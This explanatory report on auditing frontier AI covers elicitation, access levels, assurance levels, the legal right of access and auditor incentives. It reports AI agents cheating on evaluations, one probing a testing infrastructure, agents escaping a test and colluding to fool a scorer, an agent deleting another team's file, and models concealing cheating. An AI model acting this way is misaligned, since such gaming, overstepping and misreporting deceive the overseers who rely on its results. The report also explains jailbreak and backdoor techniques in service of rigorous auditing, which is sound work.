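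Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability by giving it suitable instructions, tools and enough attempts. Even a change in the set-up that isn't meant to make a model look better or worse can affect the result. For example, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR ran five models on the same tasks in two software frameworks. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in the first framework and 6.0 in the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in the first and 164 in the second. The intervals around these figures were wide, only two models showed a statistically significant difference in scores, and the gap nearly vanished on a newer set of tasks.

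Attackers may also be far more persistent than auditors. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) invited the public to attack 22 models, with cash prizes for getting them to carry out any of 44 harmful behaviours. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about one in 29. At that average rate, a team making only 20 independent attempts would have an even chance of finding nothing.

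A model can also pass a test by cheating, without having the skill the test is meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined hacking exercises in which a model had to find a hidden string of characters while following stated rules. An automated monitor read everything each model did. All five models sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the system they were running on. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives rates ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4.

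These are attempts to cheat, and AISI's staff review transcripts by hand so that successful cheating doesn't inflate published scores. The monitor may also have missed some cases. Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable, because they did not consistently admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. In one exercise that AISI had accidentally made unsolvable, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure.

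The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, searched its own test logs in 2025 and found that AI models had cheated successfully on some of its tests. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, GPT-5 solved three by finding answers online. On a set of 15 tasks in which a model was supposed to exploit a particular software flaw, several models got credit without using it. GPT-4o, for example, flooded a server with random data until it stopped responding. Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's tests, though attempts were much more common.

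Cheating can lead an auditor to overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities. It makes the model look more skilled than it is, which can cause a false alarm in a test for dangerous abilities. But if the auditor discards every run with cheating in it, the score may be too low, because the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It also worries that rushed evaluators won't have time for the checks that catch cheating.

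**Different behaviour under test.** Audit results would be unreliable if models behaved well only when they recognised a test. The evidence that they do is thinner, but test conditions can clearly matter a great deal. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a commentary from December 2026, reports that changing the stated objective in an OpenAI experiment shifted GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate by up to 74 percentage points. This doesn't prove that the model is hiding anything, since it may just be following different instructions, but auditors still have to decide which instructions resemble real use. Reading a model's chain of thought may not reveal whether it is hiding something, because AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it there. White-box methods offer another source of evidence.

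**Tests unlike real use.** Testers often examine one agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) at a time, while companies increasingly run agents in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents to see whether cheating spreads between them. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. An auditor who had tested only single agents would have had no warning of this problem, although the rates in a real company could be quite different from those in the experiments.

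Something similar happened outside the laboratory in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a hacking test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

Tests can also exaggerate a model's abilities. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. This is one commentator's analysis, and staff may give a model vaguer tasks than those in a benchmark. But vague tasks are part of real work, so a high benchmark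 score alone is weak evidence that a model could replace a research team.

**Tuning to a known test.** When a company knows which test it must pass, it can adjust the system until it passes, whether or not the changes make it safer. Suppose each version of an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing the audit. If the developer privately tries ten equally unsafe versions, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If the developer submits only that version, the auditor sees a clean result and doesn't learn about the other nine. Secret test questions make this harder, although a company can still practise on similar ones. Even a company that means to play fair can get a misleading score on a public test. GPT-5 was able to find the Cybench answers because people had published solutions to the original challenges.

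**Changes after the audit.** A developer may update the model, give it new tools or loosen a safeguard soon after an audit. New models also arrive quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and that the estimated time horizon rose from about five hours to about 12. A yearly audit would have missed the change for months. Behaviour can also shift without a software update. Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

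Brundage and colleagues propose periodically reviewing things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, and automatically monitoring things that change fast. They also propose a fresh review after a new release or a serious incident. This seems right, but it makes an audit a continuing expense, and someone has to decide which changes are big enough to reopen the verdict.

A moderate loss of accuracy can change the decision in the earlier example. If weak elicitation and unrealistic tests cut the share of unsafe deployments that the audit catches from 80% to 60%, then 40 of the 850 deployments that pass are unsafe. That is 4.7%, almost twice the limit at a cost ratio of 1 to 40. Running the same tests ten times as often would not fix this, because the extra runs would miss the same deployments.

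### What a ranking adds: the Gray Swan tracker

A test may show which of two models does better even when nobody can say how safe either one is in absolute terms. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, publishes such comparisons on 17 benchmarks and keeps the test items private. One benchmark scores agents by the share of runs in which they cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

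Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Faisal reports several results in between:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Differences as large as the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are very unlikely to be luck, and they give a regulator reason to investigate the models at the bottom of the table first. The table also shows that low rates are achievable, so a company whose agents cheat in half of all runs can hardly argue that cheating is unavoidable. The regulator could ask what the company's rivals do differently. The fall from 14.1% to 4.1% between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 suggests that a single developer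 can improve substantially from one model to the next.

Smaller differences between models are less certain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate on these scenarios might be close to GPT-6.2 Astra's or Gemini 4 Neon's. A rule that banned models scoring above 5% would allow Opus 5.5, even though its true rate could be above 5%.

An average can also hide whether a model's cheating is concentrated in one scenario or spread across all of them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first would be easy to keep away from the task that causes trouble, while the second could fail on any task. The average also doesn't measure how serious the cheating was, because deleting another team's file counts the same as a shortcut that harms nobody.

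The score also doesn't predict how often customers will see cheating. A model that cheated in 0.8% of test runs would cheat 8,000 times a day if it did a million tasks a day and cheated at the same rate. But the actual number could be much lower if the test scenarios contain more temptation than ordinary work, or higher if the agents work in teams like those in Vaid's experiments.

A model that does well on one hazard may do badly on another. Google's newest Gemini models did worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models on cheating, but Faisal notes they were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads. A regulator would have to weigh these results for the use in question. Resistance to hidden instructions matters more for an agent that reads email from strangers than for one that works only on a company's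 own files.

In the tracker's tests of safeguards against biological misuse, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 2.9%, which is the chance that a single attack breaks through. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them would have a 77% chance of at least one success. A success wouldn't necessarily give them a usable weapon, but the single-attempt figure is a poor measure of how well the safeguards would stop a determined attacker who can keep trying.

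Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private tests to AI developers, so its income depends partly on the companies it ranks. Publishing the results for every model at least lets outsiders look for favouritism. But the questions are kept secret so that companies can't study them, which means outsiders can't check whether the questions are good.

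Test results for one model are weak evidence about related models. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon came out six days apart in November 2026. On the cheating test, Hydrogen scored 18.6% and Neon scored 8.0%, so an auditor could not have cleared one based on the other's result.

### Why capability is getting harder to measure

Comparisons and capability thresholds both need tests that the best models can still fail, and these are running out. When METR updated its time-horizon tests in January 2026, it had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. For 26 of those 31, METR had estimated the human time instead of measuring it.

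Adding tasks also changed the estimates. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and an early GPT-4's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although the models were the same. Nearly all the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. But if a law had set its threshold at 180 minutes, the new tasks would have moved GPT-5 from below it to above it.

The uncertainty soon grew. Cotra, who works at METR, reported in March that its interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do most of the tasks in the set, so the estimate of its upper limit depended almost entirely on the few that remained. An auditor could not have said with confidence whether the model's horizon was above 24 hours.

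METR added much longer tasks for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). The paper found that some of the models' abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Measuring how long people need for very long tasks is expensive. If three skilled people each did 30 tasks that took 24 hours, they would spend 2,160 hours in total, which is more than one person's full working year. By the time they finished, testing the next models might require harder tasks.

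Judgement is also hard to test, because there is no pass-or-fail check, like those for software, for whether a researcher has picked a promising question. METR therefore included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models graded philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the researchers found none of the evaluations useful and that the models graded the arguments less well than people did.

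This matters for thresholds such as Anthropic's, which concerns models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers. Results on coding tasks alone could make a model look closer to that threshold than it is, since research also takes judgement. Results on judgement tasks take longer to collect and depend on the scorers' opinions, so two competent auditors might reach different verdicts. For now, people rather than AI also have to design the harder tests auditors need, while the models being tested improve every few months.

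## What auditors need to see, and the legal right to see it

Access limits what an auditor can find, and unless a law provides otherwise, the company under audit decides how much to give. A harder test won't help an auditor who can run it only on the version of a model that the developer chooses to share. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) divides access into levels and compares what auditors can do with each. It reports that, as far as the public knew, outside audits of leading models had mainly used the weakest level, which allows only queries.

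### Levels of access

An auditor who can only query a system, which is called black-box access, can still prove that a failure exists, because one harmful answer is enough. For the hiring tool, the auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries show how the actual system behaves, whatever its internal design.

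But queries can't rule out failures that the auditor didn't think to look for. Suppose a saboteur has trained a model to drop its safeguards whenever a prompt contains a particular string of eight lower-case letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so an auditor who tried a million at random would have about a 1 in 209,000 chance of hitting the right one. Queries also don't show which part of a system produced a result. If a chatbot won't explain how to make a weapon, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference would matter if criminals stole the model, because they could run it without the filter. Asking the model to explain itself isn't a reliable way to find out, since Casper and colleagues note that such explanations tend not to match its reasoning.

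Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000. An auditor who collects 100 answers has about a 10% chance of seeing it comply. An auditor who can see the probabilities needs only one query to learn that the model had a 0.1% chance of opening with "Sure" instead of a refusal. They can then reword the prompt repeatedly and keep each change that raises that chance. The probabilities don't explain why the model would comply.

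White-box access covers the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes an input) and the gradients, which show how the result would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. An auditor can use gradients to search automatically for inputs that defeat the safeguards. Many of these inputs look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to try them. Researchers used gradients from openly available models to build attacks that also worked on closed models, including some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. An auditor with only query access can also use attacks built on open models, but will miss weaknesses specific to the audited model.

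An auditor with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training almost entirely. An auditor could train away the refusals of the imagined model with strong hacking skills and measure the capabilities that remain, which are roughly what a thief would have. This partly remedies weak elicitation, because the auditor no longer has to find ways around the refusals.

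Studying a model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the model has to collect conversations and look for signs of pandering, but one who can see its activations can check whether the model represents users as conservative or liberal. If it doesn't, it can hardly tailor its answers to their politics. These methods are imperfect, however, and a poor detector may miss a representation that is there.

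An auditor with full access to the weights still can't see how the company built the system or how the company uses it. For that, the auditor needs what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which covers documents, source code, training data, internal test results and deployment details. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets, for instance, found hateful and sexual content, some of it related to child abuse, that others had overlooked. Internal test results help auditors focus on what the company hasn't tested. Staff can explain decisions that the documents leave unclear, and logs record what a system did in real use.

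For the hiring tool, the employer's records probably matter more than the model's weights. Only those records can show who applied, which cut-off the recruiters actually used and how well the people they hired did the job. But an auditor who relies on records can miss anything the employer never wrote down or chose to leave out.

Brundage and colleagues extend the list for frontier models. They want auditors to be able to test versions without safeguards, since these show the worst case if the safeguards fail. They also want auditors to see records of how a company has used its computing power, which could reveal an undisclosed large training run.

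The same access can become less informative as models change. A right to read a model's chain of thought is less useful if the model does more of its reasoning elsewhere. In a September 2026 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited safety researchers who had warned about technical changes affecting GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought. They feared the changes would make it harder to detect abuse and investigate incidents.

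### The AI Assurance Levels

An auditor's finding that a model has no dangerous ability is stronger evidence if the auditor fine-tuned the model for months than if they queried it for a week. Casper and colleagues therefore want every audit to disclose what access the auditor had. Brundage and colleagues go further with their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which combine access, time and how much the auditor trusts the company.

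| Level | Duration | Typical access, added at each level | What an audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; chain of thought; a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of logs; safety cases; decision records; interviews across the company | Problems outside the sampled areas; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
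| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on hardware; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion; hardware that someone compromised before delivery |

The levels support different conclusions. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that they had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company had followed its release procedure. An AAL-4 audit should be reliable even if the company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need an audit at this level to verify an agreement between the United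 States and China.

The paper proposes AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI because it matches the best current practice, so companies can meet it now. The baseline is modest, since the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, and the paper concedes that some other professions wouldn't call such work an audit. For the leading developers, the near-term goal is AAL-2, where auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves and check that the model they tested is the one in use. In January 2026 the paper described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. The recommendations therefore reflect what auditors can do as well as what the risks might justify. If a model could help someone cripple a power grid, a regulator might reasonably want more assurance than AAL-2 provides and be unable to get it.

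According to Brundage and colleagues, even the best existing AI assessments lack features that are standard in older industries. Financial auditors, for example, routinely use a company's confidential records, while most outside assessments of AI use only public information and public products. Readers often can't tell the conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. When developers share more, they usually do so under individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can influence the assessment's timing, its scope and what the assessor publishes.

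### Access by agreement

Under a voluntary agreement, an assessor sees only what the developer agrees to show, and the developer can decline to renew. METR asked people not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits because it had worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. Terms have since improved. In May 2026, METR's lawyers described a pilot in which METR assessed the risk of losing control of models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR had technical access to the models, reviewed non-public information about them and wrote a private report for each company (Neal & Leroy, 2026).

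The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much the terms matter. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to METR's account, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. Blumenthal's letter cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms and allowed data on only one week. Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks. Even an accurate account of one week can lead readers to underestimate the problem. Although the team worked on site, six days was also less time than even an AAL-1 audit would typically take.

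In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-level access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. The four embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, under "scoped rules of access", studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

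NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it falls short of that promise, but welcomed it because the assessors are credible and OpenAI let them in voluntarily. Both points seem right. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least learn what its team couldn't examine.

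### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a great deal from people employed by the company they are evaluating. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it.

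OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the breach, and it hasn't disclosed specific reasons.

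The three researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told, though not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff hadn't acted when she asked them to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

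The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company that gives outsiders access needs rules about confidential information that it can enforce, and the reason Wang reports has no obvious connection to METR. OpenAI chose METR for its embedded assessments the following month, so the dismissals did not end that relationship. But the dismissals could affect future audits even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Employees who think they might lose their jobs for speaking frankly to an evaluator will probably say less, and the evaluator won't know what they left out. Clear written rules about what staff may share would protect both the company and its employees. OpenAI's protocols for the embedded assessments include a part on discussions with employees.

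### Legal rights of access

The EU's AI Act gives public authorities the right of access. The European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. It can also evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents and information aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk (a large-scale risk from the most capable models). For an evaluation, it can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, but it has to give its reasons and set a deadline. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026.

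For high-risk systems, a category that includes hiring tools, the Act takes a stepwise approach. National authorities can see the documentation and the data that the developer used for training and testing. They can demand source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and if checks of the data and documents have proved insufficient. This protects companies from unnecessary demands, but it also means that an authority may spend months on documents before it can look at the code. An auditor whom a developer hires privately gains none of these powers. (Researchers who study large online platforms have a separate right to data under another EU law.)

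Section 5(e) of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would give the right to private assessors instead. It would require the very largest developers to give their licensed verifiers (IVOs) timely access on request to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems, and to all other information "reasonably necessary" for assessment and continuous monitoring. Developers could impose reasonable security and confidentiality rules, but only ones narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier's report would have to describe every material limit on scope, access or information.

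The separate yearly compliance auditors would have a similar right to information but less protection against restrictions. A developer could make them read everything on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copy documents, and the bill doesn't require these restrictions to be narrowly tailored. An auditor without notes or copies would find it hard to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

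The bill leaves room for disagreement over what is "reasonably necessary". It mentions systems but not weights or fine-tuning. A verifier could argue that it can't judge the danger from a stolen model without fine-tuning it, while the developer could argue that queries are enough. If they couldn't agree, the Attorney General could seek a court order and a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. Refusing one request for a whole year would cost a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue at most $365 million, or about 0.7% of that revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion. The court order is therefore the stronger threat, but a new model may be on sale before a judge rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend quick, independent mediation for this reason.

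The bill also doesn't specify what a verifier should conclude when a developer refuses access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors can. Suppose 10% of deployments are unsafe, and developers refuse a particular request for 30% of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 deployments, 30 unsafe and 45 safe ones would involve a refusal, so a deployment with a refusal would have a 40% chance of being unsafe, up from 10%. If developers of safe and unsafe systems refused equally often, because they all guard the same trade secrets, a refusal wouldn't change the 10% estimate. An adverse inference is therefore most reasonable when the developer still refuses after the auditor has offered a secure way to share the information.

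### Objections and secure methods

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. An audit that leaked a frontier model's weights could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Training methods are trade secrets, and an auditor who works for several rivals might reveal one company's methods to another. Logs can contain users' private conversations. Export controls may restrict what foreign nationals on an audit team can see.

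Auditors can avoid some of these dangers by working on the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave. The International Atomic Energy Agency already works this way in a field where leaks are at least as dangerous, employing more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to examine nuclear facilities on site. Companies considering a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in the commercial decisions it could influence. Non-disclosure agreements and professional penalties add some deterrence. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Assessors can also limit what their own staff know. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information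 to information that only a small group inside METR may see.

A restricted interface lets auditors send an analysis to the developer's servers, which run it on the real model and return the result without revealing the weights. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access, because in principle auditors could run any white-box test this way. They could develop their tests on a mock model first. Such an interface is hard to design because results that look harmless can reveal too much. A small subset of the weights would probably be safe to share, but certain combinations of weights and activations might allow someone to reconstruct the model.

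Secrecy matters to auditors too, since a developer that sees the test questions can tune its next model to them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect the evaluator's secrets particularly poorly. Working on the developer's machines may make this worse. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that keep data hidden from the machine's owner, could protect both sides. The auditor's questions and the developer's model go into the enclave, and only the agreed results come out. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested such a system with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. According to Brundage and colleagues, these tests had involved only small models not in commercial use.

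Totals are often enough when the records contain personal data. An auditor can compare how often the hiring tool passes men and women using only four figures: how many of each applied and how many of each scored above the cut-off. The auditor would still have to check a sample of individual records, because an employer could supply the wrong totals. A developer might let an AI model summarise chat logs that are too sensitive to share, but the auditor then has to rely on the summary and on whoever set up the model.

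Confidential work can still produce a public report if someone independent checks the redactions. When Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) reviewed the redactions and judged them justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where METR noted otherwise. Readers have to trust METR on this, but that is better than relying on the developer alone. The FRONTIER Act would require the public version of a verifier's report to describe and justify each redaction. If officials thought a developer had removed too much, they could ask the Commerce Department to compare the public version with the full report.

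Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act counts a company as a large developer only after it has spent $1 billion on AI over three years, and three yearly audits at $1 million each would come to 0.3% of that. Staff time and launch delays may well cost the company more than the audits themselves. A firm that sells hiring software to small employers could not afford these audits, so its auditors would have to rely mainly on queries and the employers' records.

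## Who may audit, who pays, and who supervises the auditors

An auditor with good tests and full access may still be lenient with a company that can replace it. In most audit markets, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report. An auditor that gives a client a failing result risks losing that client, and a reputation for strictness may deter others. Even without a bribe, the auditor can skip an awkward test or accept an explanation that an independent auditor would have questioned.

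The best-known failure of this kind is Arthur Andersen's audit of Enron. In 2000 the accounting firm earned $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other work, so it could have lost both fees by disputing the company's accounts. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a private nonprofit board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit.

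Companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a reform of third-party auditors' incentives in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), they wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed those incentives.

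### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the group the economists studied, each factory hired a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

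Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, the economists moved a randomly chosen half of them to a new system with four changes:

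- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The economists called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

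Near the end, the same colleges also made back-checks at some factories under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Airborne particle readings that auditors put just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings that back-checks found in that range | 19% | 14% |

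Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of factories as within the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found only 41% within it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives and not just from better auditors joining.

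Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the project, puts the reduction at 28%. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, to 0.11 standard deviations.

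The economists introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure each one's effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take the higher pay without doing better audits, and random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state. Software now picks the auditor, and factories pay a fixed price.

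### How far the result carries over to AI

The economists caution that their results may not hold in other industries, but they believe all third-party audit markets share the same basic conflict of interest. An AI developer that chooses and pays its auditor has the same power over that auditor as factories in Gujarat had over theirs.

Back-checks would be harder to use on AI audits. An engineer can sample the same chimney ten days later and compare the numbers, but two honest AI auditors may get different results because they used different tools or interpreted a vague standard differently. If their pay depended on agreeing with a back-check, they might all adopt its methods and miss the same dangers. A back-checker could still rerun some of the reported tests on a saved copy of the model, which would expose tests the auditor never ran or results it misreported.

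Surprise visits also help honest auditors catch dishonest companies. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while holding a safety certificate from a notified body, a private certifier that an EU member state designates. The certifier announced its visits in advance, so PIP had time to hide the evidence. EU law now requires certifiers of such devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. The equivalent for AI might be testing the version customers use without telling the developer when.

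The frontier AI market is also much smaller. Gujarat had 42 audit firms available in the first year, while only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth. Random assignment among four of them would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient auditor. But changing auditors frequently would expose trade secrets to more people, and each new auditor would need months to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in markets like this.

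The Gujarat design fits hiring tools better. Thousands of employers might need an audit, and a back-checker could recalculate men's and women's pass rates from the same records. In either market, honest reports would probably change little unless someone acted on them. The Gujarat factories cut their pollution because they expected a regulator with accurate information to punish them.

### California's rules for auditors

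California lets developers choose and pay their auditors, but it has passed two laws to supervise those auditors. Governor Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law.

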